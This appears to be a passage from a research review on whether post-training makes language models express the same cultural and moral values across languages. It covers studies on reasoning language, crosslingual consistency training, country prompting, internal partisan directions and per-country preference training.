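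Mostly the same answers changed whichever language the training text was in, and only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language, so the changes don't show that values leaked from one language into another. Perhaps the model gave nearly equal probabilities to both options on these questions, so that almost any further training could change which one it chose. Choenni and colleagues also continued the model's initial kind of training on ordinary text, which is different from training it as an assistant. Still, their result suggests that when English post-training changes a model's Arabic answers, the cause may not be English values, because training on Korean Bible verses might have changed the same answers.

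### Reasoning in English

Many recent chat models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model could read a question in Hindi, reason about it in English and then translate its conclusion. In that case, training that affected only its English reasoning would still affect the Hindi answer.

When a model judges a moral dilemma differently in English and Chinese, the cause could be the language of the dilemma or the language of the reasoning. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by also testing mixed combinations, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. The study used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. Language models translated each set into the other language. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their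 son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

Nine models completed all four combinations. The table shows how much the share of verdicts against the storyteller changed, on average, when the researchers switched one language and kept the other fixed.

| Language switched | Reddit posts | Chinese dilemmas |
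|---|---|---|
| Language of the story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story language. This is true of the overall share of harsh verdicts, but not of individual verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, switching the reasoning language flipped between 0.56 and 1.08 times as many verdicts as switching the story language, depending on the model. On the Reddit posts, the two switches flipped about the same number. Switching the story language must have made some verdicts harsher and others milder, so that the changes largely cancelled out, while switching the reasoning language moved verdicts more in one direction. For someone asking about a single dilemma, the story language therefore matters about as much as the reasoning language.

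The models were more lenient in Chinese, but they seemed to base their verdicts on much the same considerations in every language combination. The researchers estimated how strongly concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority affected each model's verdicts, and ranked the concerns by their effect. The rankings correlated at 0.88 on average between language combinations, so the milder standard in Chinese did not come from giving, say, loyalty a much higher priority. A model can therefore reach different verdicts in two languages without expressing the values of a different culture in each.

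The mild standard may not have much to do with Chinese culture either. The models' Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to come with milder verdicts. The researchers also told the models to act as native speakers who think only in the chosen language, which may have led them to play a role. When told to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the models changed their verdicts less often, though the effect didn't disappear. Some models, especially Chinese ones, often didn't follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among the models that mostly followed it, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the story language on the Chinese dilemmas, rather than twice.

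The mixed tests could not include Gemini 2.5 Flash or OpenAI's o4-mini because neither model produced Chinese reasoning even when instructed to. If they reasoned in English, a Chinese user could not tell from the answer that the verdict was based on English reasoning.

### A mathematical analogy

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason in English even if every problem it sees is in another language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* showed this for mathematics, so the result is only an analogy for moral questions. The researchers translated school mathematics problems into five languages and trained three small chat models on them, one language at a time. They rewarded correct answers, whatever language the models reasoned in. The table shows some of the results.

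| Problems in | Model | Reasoning in that language, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | OLMo 2 1B | 76% → 0.3% | 26% → 60% |
| Chinese | Llama 3.2 3B | 96% → 94% | 62% → 69% |
| Chinese | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 92% → 93% | 62% → 63% |
| Ukrainian | Llama 3.2 3B | 83% → 0.3% | 54% → 71% |
| Thai | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 87% → 8% | 37% → 68% |

OLMo 2, whose initial training was mostly in English, switched almost completely from Chinese to English. Llama and Qwen kept reasoning in Chinese, but Llama stopped reasoning in Ukrainian and Qwen stopped reasoning in Thai. This happens because a model generates several solutions to each problem during training, and a few happen to be in English. If the English solutions are correct more often, they earn more reward, so the model writes in English more often, until it hardly uses the other language.

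Training on harder problems makes the switch more likely. Qwen kept 94% of its reasoning in Korean when the researchers trained it on the school problems alone, but 14.5% when they added harder ones. The difference also appeared outside mathematics, on general-knowledge questions in Korean. The model trained with the harder problems wrote 23% of its words in Korean, compared with 72% for the model trained on the school problems alone.

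No program can check whether an answer about abortion is correct, so this kind of training doesn't directly reward English reasoning about abortion. But if a model learns to reason in English about mathematics and then does the same with general knowledge, it might do so with moral questions too. The researchers didn't test this. They did prevent the switch to English by adding a reward for staying in the language of the problem. This kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy, so a company that cares mainly about test scores has a reason not to use it.

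### Rewarding the same answer everywhere

Preference training closes most of the gap between two languages if it uses the same reward in both, as the earlier calculation for Swedish and Arabic showed. Developers may also want to close the gap. A model that names the capital of Italy correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili is defective, and an obvious fix is to train it to give the same answer in both languages.

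Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed a method for this. It is another analogy, because they tested it on factual and commonsense questions and not on values. In theory, their training leads to

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × π₀(y′ | x′)^β,

where x′ and y′ are the translations of the request x and the answer y into the other language. The model's new probability for an answer thus depends on its old probabilities in both languages. Each language has its own β, which determines how much the other language counts, and the two values multiply to 1. The next table applies the formula to the Swedish and Arabic example.

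| | Yes in Swedish | Yes in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 20% |
| Equal weights (β = 1 for both) | 50% | 50% |
| Swedish as the anchor (β = 0.1 for Swedish, 10 for Arabic) | 78% | over 99.9% |

With equal weights, the model gives both groups a compromise that matches neither. With Swedish as the anchor, the Swedish answers hardly move and the Arabic ones go far past them, because the formula raises the Swedish odds, 4 to 1, to the 10th power, just as preference training with a small β does with the judges' odds.

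Liu and colleagues used English as the anchor for Swahili. The training changed 54% of the model's Swahili answers but only 19% of its English ones. Accuracy rose by 4 points in Swahili and didn't fall in English. When they made Swahili the anchor instead, English accuracy fell by almost 12 points. So copying from English makes sense for exam questions. But the method responds to any disagreement between languages, whether it comes from missing knowledge or cultural difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural variation.

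Applying the method only to factual questions could also make a model's answers to moral questions more consistent across languages, even if the developer didn't intend it. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on 390 microeconomics questions, its answers in anatomy, genetics and mathematics also became more consistent across languages, by 10 to 11 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary DPO had a similar effect. Training five models to prefer correct answers to wrong ones in 12 languages raised their consistency by 1 to 12 points, because the correct answer is the same in every language.

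### Where chat models still differ

Even so, chat models do not express identical values in every language. The forum post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* collected ratings from two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The models rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, with 20 ratings for each topic in each of four languages. In Arabic, they generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower and religion higher.

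This is the direction one would expect if the models reflected opinion in Arab countries. The Chinese ratings fit less well. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese, although in the survey data Haslett and colleagues used, Chinese people accept it less than Americans do. Ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality were fairly stable across languages.

The differences were also modest. The standard deviation between languages averaged 6.0 points for GPT-5.4, 6.9 for Opus and 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. Sonnet rated almost everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. Those refusals are hardly evidence of Hindi speakers' values. The author describes the test as showing a general trend rather than a coherent set of values for each language, which seems right for a small test with a single question format.

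### Do the differences follow the speakers?

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether chat models adapt to a language's speakers, using English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They reasoned that if the initial training text determines a model's values, its answers in Danish and Dutch should resemble Danish and Dutch opinion, since each language is mostly spoken in one country. If English post-training determines those values, the answers should resemble American opinion.

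The researchers tested three of Google's Gemma 2 chat models and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying several random people about a topic and write their responses, rather than give its own opinion. GPT-3.5 Turbo then classified each response as for or against. The researchers ranked the topics by the share of responses in favour and compared the ranking with survey results from each country.

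In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to Dutch people. In Danish, three were closer to Americans than to Danes, and in Portuguese none was closer to Americans than to people in Portugal and Brazil. Neither explanation predicts this mixture. The amount of text in each language doesn't explain it either, since there is almost certainly more Dutch text online than Danish.

Even a uniform result wouldn't have shown that English post-training was the cause, because American-looking answers in Dutch could come just as well from the English text in the initial training. The measurements were also noisy. The models' answers to reworded questions agreed with each other less than repeated samples of real people do, and the best match with any population was a correlation of about 0.4. Most of the countries' opinions correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95, so telling a Dutch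 profile from an American one requires fairly precise answers.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with native speakers correcting the translations. Asking in a country's language changed the answers, but naming the country in the prompt brought them closer to what its people say. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. So a model may have learned something about what people in a country think but not use it when the language of the question is the only clue, as it is with most users.

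The models remained biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt. American or Western influence does not easily explain why Japan is in this group. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, but progressive answers on subjects such as social tolerance. A model that usually answers near the middle of the scale will resemble countries whose averages are also near the middle, so part of the bias may be a side effect of neutral answers.

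### Different verdicts, similar reasons

Comparing models with a national average can hide whether they reason as people in that country do. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined both the verdicts and the reasons that 13 openly available models gave in six languages. One of its four collections of dilemmas, UniMoral, has separate judgements from people in each language. The researchers scored how well the models matched the majority judgement, with 1 as a perfect score.

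| Language | Match with local judgements |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models were much better at predicting English speakers' judgements than Hindi speakers'. Because people had judged the dilemmas in their own language, a poor translation can't explain the gap. But the scores also depend on skill, since a model that misreads a Hindi dilemma or doesn't answer in the required form will score badly whatever values it would otherwise express.

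The reasons the models gave varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was most common. Farid and colleagues interpret this as a Western style of reasoning that has spread to the models' answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

The evidence for this interpretation is limited. It comes from the explanations of a single model, Qwen 3.5 27B, which another model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted into ten ethical traditions. One expert checked 40 of the explanations, in English and Hindi only. One of the other collections includes questions written to test utilitarian judgement, which the researchers translated into all the languages, so some similarity in the reasons is expected. The researchers also had no explanations from Arabic or Russian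 speakers to compare with the model's, and people in Cairo, for example, may well mention consequences as often as the model does.

Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of another model, OLMo 2 32B, for phrases that matched its answers. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that similar moral reasoning can come from different sources. But a search for identical phrases was very unlikely to match an Arabic answer with an English page, even if the model had learned the idea in English, so the shared reasoning may still have come from English text.

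Still, the general pattern agrees with what Li and colleagues found for Chinese and English. In both studies, changing the language changed verdicts more than it changed the considerations behind them. If a model expressed the values of each language's speakers, its verdicts should differ because it weighs loyalty, duty or harm differently. Verdicts that differ for other reasons make a model look more culturally varied than it is.

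### Warmer in Hindi, stricter in English

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, examined real conversations rather than survey answers. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given one of three Claude models a subjective task, such as giving advice. The conversations were in the 20 most common languages on its website, with about 5,000 for each combination of model and language.

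Claude then labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each answer expressed. From these labels, the researchers calculated four axes that group values that tend to occur together:

- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour about uncertainty or a polished, confident result

Claude's answers differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, even after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. As an example, Anthropic says that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is.

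That matters to users, but it isn't evidence about whether Claude's moral opinions differ, because an answer can be warm or strict whether it supports or opposes abortion. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation in the labels, so differences in how much Claude's answers favour tradition or family loyalty could easily be in the other 85%.

Another problem is that Claude labelled the conversations. It might have counted polite phrases that are routine in Hindi as warmth, which would turn a difference in manners into an apparent difference in values. Since the same model family wrote and labelled the answers, the labeller may also miss values that its own training made standard.

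Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. It mentions that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, Claude might differ in Hindi mainly because the training had less effect there, and a company that improved its Hindi data could remove the difference without meaning to.

### The same gap can have opposite histories

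Suppose a chat model answers yes 20 percentage points more often in Swedish than in Arabic. If its base model had a gap of 60 points, post-training removed two thirds of the gap. If its base model had a gap of 5 points, post-training made the gap four times as large. Testing only the chat model would not show whether post-training narrowed or widened the gap.

The remaining differences between languages can't refute the claim that post-training narrows models' values across languages, because the tests by Rystrøm and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Anthropic, and those in the forum post, covered only finished models. The main results of Farid and colleagues compare languages, not stages of training. Similar answers in Dutch and English also don't show that post-training made them similar, because the base model's answers may already have been similar.

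*It's the humans, not the data* compared base and chat models in English, French and Chinese, but it measured which side the models took in disputes between countries, not which cultural values they expressed. Other studies lack something else needed to test whether the narrowing carries across languages.

| Study | Base and chat versions | Languages | Survey of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Base only | 13 | Yes |
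| Ziaei | Both | English only | Yes |
| *It's the humans, not the data* | Both | 3 | No |
| Rystrøm and colleagues | Chat only | 4 | Yes |

None of the studies discussed so far combines matched base and chat models, many languages, and survey answers from people who speak those languages. The claim that post-training makes values more alike "in every language" is therefore plausible but unproven.

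### The missing experiment

The experiment would ask a base model and its chat version the same questions in perhaps 20 languages, and compare their answers with survey responses from speakers of each language. The World Values Survey has official translations, so researchers wouldn't need machine translation. Languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, would give the clearest comparison. For Arabic, the researchers would have to combine respondents from several countries and report how much those countries differ.

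The size of the gap between languages is not a good enough measure, because random errors and a preference for the first option can also create a gap. If post-training makes a model better at answering questions, the gap may shrink just because there are fewer errors. A better measure is how closely the differences between a model's answers follow the differences between people's answers. For each question, let hₗ be the average answer of people who speak language l, and mₗ the model's average answer in that language. The slope

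b = Σ(mₗ − m̄)(hₗ − h̄) / Σ(hₗ − h̄)²,

where m̄ and h̄ are the averages over all languages, is 1 if the model's answers differ between languages exactly as people's do. It is 0 if the model's answers are the same in every language, and about 0 on average if they differ only at random.

With only two languages, the slope is the model's gap divided by the people's gap. If 80% of Swedish speakers and 20% of Arabic speakers answer yes, the base model from the running example has a slope of 1 and the chat model has a slope of 0. The model that used Swedish as an anchor answers yes more often in Arabic than in Swedish, by 22 points, so its slope is about −0.4. Without the sign, that gap might look like surviving cultural variety.

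Researchers would have to give both versions of a model the same plain-text prompts, shuffle the answer options and use several wordings, since prompt format, option order and wording can all change the answers. They should also collect open-ended answers, as Bhatia and colleagues did. For chat models that write out their reasoning, they should record the language of that reasoning.

Finding suitable models may be harder. Researchers need a model that is good at many languages and has a public copy from each training stage. The OLMo family has these copies, but Farid and colleagues describe OLMo 2 as primarily an English-language model. Tülu 3 may be a better choice because its base model, Llama 3.1, was trained on more text in other languages.

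Even a clear drop in the slope wouldn't prove that English examples caused it. To test that, researchers could train several copies of one base model on equal amounts of data. One copy would get English examples, another the same examples translated into many languages, and a third examples that people around the world had written in their own languages. A fourth would get ordinary text with no requests or answers, to measure how many of the model's answers change after any further training. Choenni and colleagues saw such changes.

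If the slope fell with English examples but not with those written around the world, the likely cause would be the language and origin of the examples. If it fell equally with all three sets of examples but not with ordinary text, learning to be an assistant would explain the drop better than learning from English. If the slope was already close to zero in the base model, as the results of Arora and colleagues suggest for much smaller models, post-training could not have reduced it much.

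## Whether the lost variety can be recovered

Post-training might erase what a base model learned about how people in different countries think, or it might change only what the model writes when nobody asks for a particular view. Developers would have to use new data to reteach any knowledge the model had lost, but a sentence in the prompt or a little extra training might bring out knowledge it still has.

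If post-training erases knowledge, a chat model's internal states should no longer distinguish views that the base model's states did, and naming a country in the prompt should do little to bring answers closer to opinion there. If post-training only changes which views the model expresses by default, those internal distinctions should survive, and naming the country should bring answers much closer. Training on a few topics should also improve answers on others, because the model only has to learn which of the perspectives it already knows to adopt.

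It may be possible to recover a country's average values but not the variety of views within it. For example, a chat model's answers might still reflect that Jordanians are on average more religious than Swedes, but the model might be unable to simulate Jordanians who disagree with one another. No method can recover a perspective that the base model never had, so retraining may sometimes add new perspectives rather than restore lost ones.

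### Partisan knowledge beneath neutral answers

The most direct evidence comes from inside a single model and concerns American party politics rather than culture. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's chat version. Earlier research had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the chat model's internal states that separates Republican from Democratic language. When one tweet from each party is scored along this direction, the scores correctly identify which is which 93.5% of the time.

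Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak. The base model took a side in many of its political completions, though not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The chat model described Medicare for All as a proposed reform and gave arguments for and against abortion access. Its scores along the partisan direction also varied less, ranging from −0.01 to 0.39, compared with −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model. The standard deviation was 0.07 for the chat model and 0.235 for the base model.

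These scores vary from sentence to sentence, so a narrower range of scores is not the same as less varied answers to one repeated question. The base model's highest score came when it continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice. Its lowest came from a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union. A model can imitate whichever organization a sentence mentions and still answer any single question the same way each time.

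Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state into a few active components, some of which have a recognizable meaning. One component corresponded to attacks on Joe Biden and another to progressive advocacy. When Tam added the anti-Biden component to the base model's internal state, the model called federal diversity programmes "a joke". With the progressive component, it called them a moral imperative. The chat model described the programmes neutrally in both cases.

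Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to what the model writes. The chat model clearly still distinguishes the parties, since researchers found the partisan direction in that model. It is less certain that the base model had the same structure, because Tam did not look for a separate direction there and warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. Tam also points out that adding a component moves the partisan score equally in both models, but adding the same vector would do this in any two models.

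The connection seems to have become weaker or harder to trigger rather than being cut. In the earlier research, pushing the chat model's state along the whole partisan direction made it write partisan text, although sometimes for the wrong party.

Another of Tam's results shows how easily researchers can misread internal scores. The chat model gave neutral answers, but its average score was 0.169, on the Republican side. Most of that score came from a constant that reflects the tweets used to build the autoencoder. The contribution from active components came mostly from a component for formal writing with numbered points, a style more common in Republicans' tweets. A researcher looking for national values inside a model could similarly mistake formal Korean for respect for authority.

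We can't assume that cultural knowledge survives in the same way, because Tam studied one model, one country and one language. But Tam's result fits Yu and colleagues' finding that base models already distinguish moral concerns and that their chat versions still do, though sometimes less clearly. Researchers could test whether cultural knowledge survives by looking for directions that separate Jordanian from Swedish opinion in the base and chat versions independently, and then checking whether each direction affects the model's answers.

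### What naming a country brings back

If knowledge about other countries survives post-training, naming a country in the prompt should bring it out. In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with survey results from around the world. All five expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries. These models therefore had some usable knowledge about most countries, but they didn't apply it by default.

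In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and compared several ways of indicating a country. They used 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and English in Kenya. Some prompts used only the local language. Others added "I am from Jordan", told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked how it thought someone from Jordan would answer.

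The researchers measured the distance between the model's answer and the answers of people in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered options, they used the Wasserstein distance. They then calculated how much each prompt reduced this distance compared with the plain English question. A negative figure means that the distance grew.

| Model | Language only | "I am from..." | "Answer as if..." | "How would someone answer?" |
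|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all prompts that mentioned a country worked about equally well. "I am from Jordan", which is closest to what a user might write, helped much less in GPT-5.4 and not at all in Qwen. Using the local language alone moved three of the four models slightly in the wrong direction.

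Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced its distance, initially 0.343, by about a fifth. The distance could not have fallen to zero because the model gave only one answer to each question. If people are evenly split among the four options of a scale, even the best single answer is at a distance of 0.33 from them. The improvement may therefore be a large part of what was possible. However, the study can't show from these single answers whether country prompting brings back any disagreement within a country.

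Naming a country helped most with religion, but also with gender roles and attitudes to work. Three of the four models improved most for Jordan. The models improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for all three were worse than its ordinary English answers. This is partly because the ordinary English answers were already fairly close to those countries' values, so a model needs more precise knowledge to improve on them.

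The models did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much more Indians trust institutions than people elsewhere do, and it missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models have rough information about each country's culture, which helps when a country differs from English-speaking ones in well-known ways.

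A model's rough idea of a country's values can easily become a stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as a Russian, for example, it greatly exaggerated Russian disapproval of sex between unmarried adults. Wedgwood and colleagues did not test for stereotyping, and a stereotyped answer can score well on their measure. If 80% of a country's people answer yes to a yes/no question, a model that always predicts yes is off by only 0.2, although it leaves out the 20% who answer no.

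Models built for a particular language don't clearly solve the problem either. The researchers also tested Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. When asked for predictions, Jais moved away from opinion in Arab countries by 0.022, while the four general models moved closer by between 0.036 and 0.121. Airavata did about as well as Claude in Hindi but much worse than GPT-5.4. The local models are far smaller than the general ones, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether local training data would help a larger model.

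Country prompting shows that some knowledge of other cultures remains after post-training. Some knowledge of disagreement also remains, since the chat models that Liu and colleagues tested could estimate a much wider spread of answers than they gave when answering for themselves. But neither study included base models, so post-training could still have removed some knowledge. Predicting that most Jordanians consider God important may also require only facts from an English encyclopedia, so it doesn't show that the model could still write as a base model trained on Jordanian text might.

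### Training a model for each country

Users won't always say where they are from, and the answers improve only modestly when they do. Some researchers have therefore tried to change models' default answers with further training. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) created preference data from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the WVS with a similar European survey and covers 92 countries. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries so that each sample matched the national population on sex, age and education.

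The survey contains only brief answers to fixed questions, which are very different from conversations with a chatbot. The researchers therefore gave a language model each person's background and their answers to a group of related questions, and had it write five situations in which that person might ask for advice. For each situation, the model wrote one answer that fitted the person's values and one that went against them. A second prompt expanded both answers. The researchers used only survey questions about how people should behave or what they should strive for, not those about facts or personal habits.

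They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), with about 17,000 to 19,000 comparisons per copy. To check that the models had learned more than how to answer survey questions, the researchers tested them on GLOBE, a different framework based on a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE has nine dimensions, such as how much a society values performance or accepts unequal power. The models responded to 100 dilemmas for each dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7.

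Training on survey-based data reduced the average distance from the target country's GLOBE scores by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India, compared with the original chat model. Telling the original model where the user was from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. The real survey answers did add information, since training on invented personas for India gave an improvement of 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same amount of survey-based data.

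The models improved on seven of the nine dimensions, hardly changed on gender equality, and got worse on concern for others. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may make the models' answers on gender harder to change, since matching opinion in some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work.

Evaluators in India and Japan also noticed a difference. They chose the trained model's answer over the original's as more typical of values in their country 72% and 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. These figures probably overstate the difference ordinary users would notice, because the researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. Evaluators also judged which answer was more typical, not which they agreed with, so they could have chosen a stereotyped answer.

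The trained models differed from one another much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE scores. The training data isn't the main reason, since a simple classifier could identify a person's country from the generated data 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers and 20% by chance. Training with SFT instead of DPO preserved 30% of the variation, so the training method matters.

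A model can move much closer to every country's values without learning how the countries differ. Suppose three countries score 4, 5 and 6 on some dimension and the original chat model scores 2, so its average error is 3. If training moves all three countries' models to 5, the average error falls to 0.67, a reduction of 78%, even though the models are now identical. Some of PLURAL's improvement may come from the same kind of shift, away from Llama's original values and toward values the five countries have in common.

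### Correcting the groups a model represents worst

A developer could instead retrain a model only on the groups whose opinions it gets most wrong. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested this with one survey question, which asked people to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. The researchers described 63 groups from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and had three models answer 100 times as a member of each group.

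The answers often had little to do with the group. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose 7 for nearly every group. Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model, mostly chose 7 or 8 even for Chinese people, 52% of whom answer 1. Bielik, a Polish model, was better at distinguishing between countries but not between people within them. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, while the most common answer among the men themselves was 10, chosen by 37%.

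The five groups whose answers Bielik matched worst were all American. The researchers trained it on 1,180 examples of how these groups answered other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. The training took less than 14 minutes and reduced the distance from the groups' answers about God by 16.8% on average. The distance fell for all five groups.

The model improved on religion without any religious examples, perhaps because it already contained information about how religious these groups were. But the side effects suggest that it may simply have started giving higher answers for everyone. After training, the groups Bielik did worst on were all elderly Chinese people. Higher answers across the board would have made the model more accurate for religious Americans and less accurate for secular Chinese people, even if it had learned nothing about either group.

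The method also isn't suited to restoring disagreement, because the training examples contained only each group's most common answer to each question. A model that learned these examples perfectly would give the same answer for every member of a group, so it could match the largest number of people while losing its remaining variety.

### Rewarding a country's majority view

A survey can also be used to set the rewards in reinforcement learning. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 62 WVS questions on which the most common answer differed between countries and turned each country's most common answer into a statement of its norms. For each training question, a program found the most closely related norms, and GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answer against them. An answer scored 1 if it supported at least one norm, -1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive.

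The researchers trained the chat version of Qwen 2.5 3B for nine countries, with 500 questions for each. They trained one model per country and a single model for all nine. They scored the match with WVS answers as 100 × (1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence). The table shows their results averaged over the nine countries.

| Training | One model per country | One model for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 72.5 |
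| SFT | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| CultureRL | 79.5 | 82.8 |

CultureRL improved the score of each country's separate model. The Iraqi model improved most, from 70.8 to 86.4, while the American one rose only from 74.4 to 76.7. These scores are based on the same survey as the norms, so the results on Geert Hofstede's questionnaire are more convincing. There, CultureRL roughly halved the average distance from the countries' published scores.

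The shared model matched the WVS better than the separate models did. This may be entirely because it had nine times as much training data, but some of the improvement could come from changes that help in every country, such as answering survey questions instead of avoiding them.

The reward counts a country's majority answer as right and its minority answer as wrong. If the norms in the running example were yes for Sweden and no for the Arab country, the reward would widen the gap between the two countries and remove the disagreement within each, as preference training with separate judges would.

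A model that always gives the majority's answer still gets a WVS score of 89 out of 100 when 80% of people agree with that answer, which is higher than CultureRL's average. Without a separate measure of the spread in the model's answers, we don't know how much of CultureRL's improvement came from representing people's disagreement and how much from choosing the right majority answer.

### Better matches and less variety

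In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured variety before and after this kind of training. They tested six chat models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The human data came from 14 countries: Nigeria, Morocco, Tunisia, Jordan, the United States, Bolivia, Uruguay, China, Tajikistan, Russia, Serbia, Cyprus, Australia and New Zealand.

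Each prompt described a real respondent by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the model answered a survey question as that person. The test used 31 questions, each in three wordings, and 80 people per country. For training, the researchers used the answers of 20 other people per country to the same questions. They trained one copy of each model with SFT on about 24,000 of these answers, and another without the American and Australian answers.

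Both of their measures start from the similarity between two answers. For a question with n ordered options, the similarity between answers a and b is

1 − |a − b| / (n − 1),

so answers at opposite ends score 0 and identical answers score 1. If the options have no order, only identical answers count. "Alignment" is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it simulates. "Diversity" is one minus the average similarity between the model's own answers for people from *different* countries. The researchers multiply both by 100.

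Training increased alignment in every model, by between 1.7 points for Gemma and 11.9 for Mistral. Diversity collapsed.

| Model | Diversity before | After training | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
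| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Real people scored 37.9, so the models were already less varied than people before the extra training, and much less varied after it. Leaving out the American and Australian answers didn't prevent the collapse, so an excess of Western respondents can't be its main cause.

Most models came close to giving everybody the same answer. People used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the models used between 2.1 and 2.7 before training and between 1.1 and 1.7 after it. When the question was how often people attend religious services, the models mostly chose the most common human answer, which 39% of people gave, but one copy of Qwen 3 favoured an answer that only 6% gave.

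Zhang and colleagues say the collapse happens because models learn to follow the majority or, on ordered scales, to choose a safe answer near the middle. This doesn't explain one of their own examples. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models always answered "not very much". On an ordered scale, an option that more than half of people choose always has the smallest average error, so "somewhat" was also the safer answer. The researchers had deliberately selected training data with varied answers, which may have made distrust more common in that data than among the people in the test.

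The diversity score also mixes variety between countries with variety within them, because it compares people from different countries. If 80% of Swedish speakers and 20% of Arabic speakers answer yes, a randomly chosen person from each group will disagree 68% of the time. If half of each group answers yes, the pair will still disagree 50% of the time, even though the groups don't differ. A fall in the score therefore doesn't show how much variety was lost between countries and how much within them.

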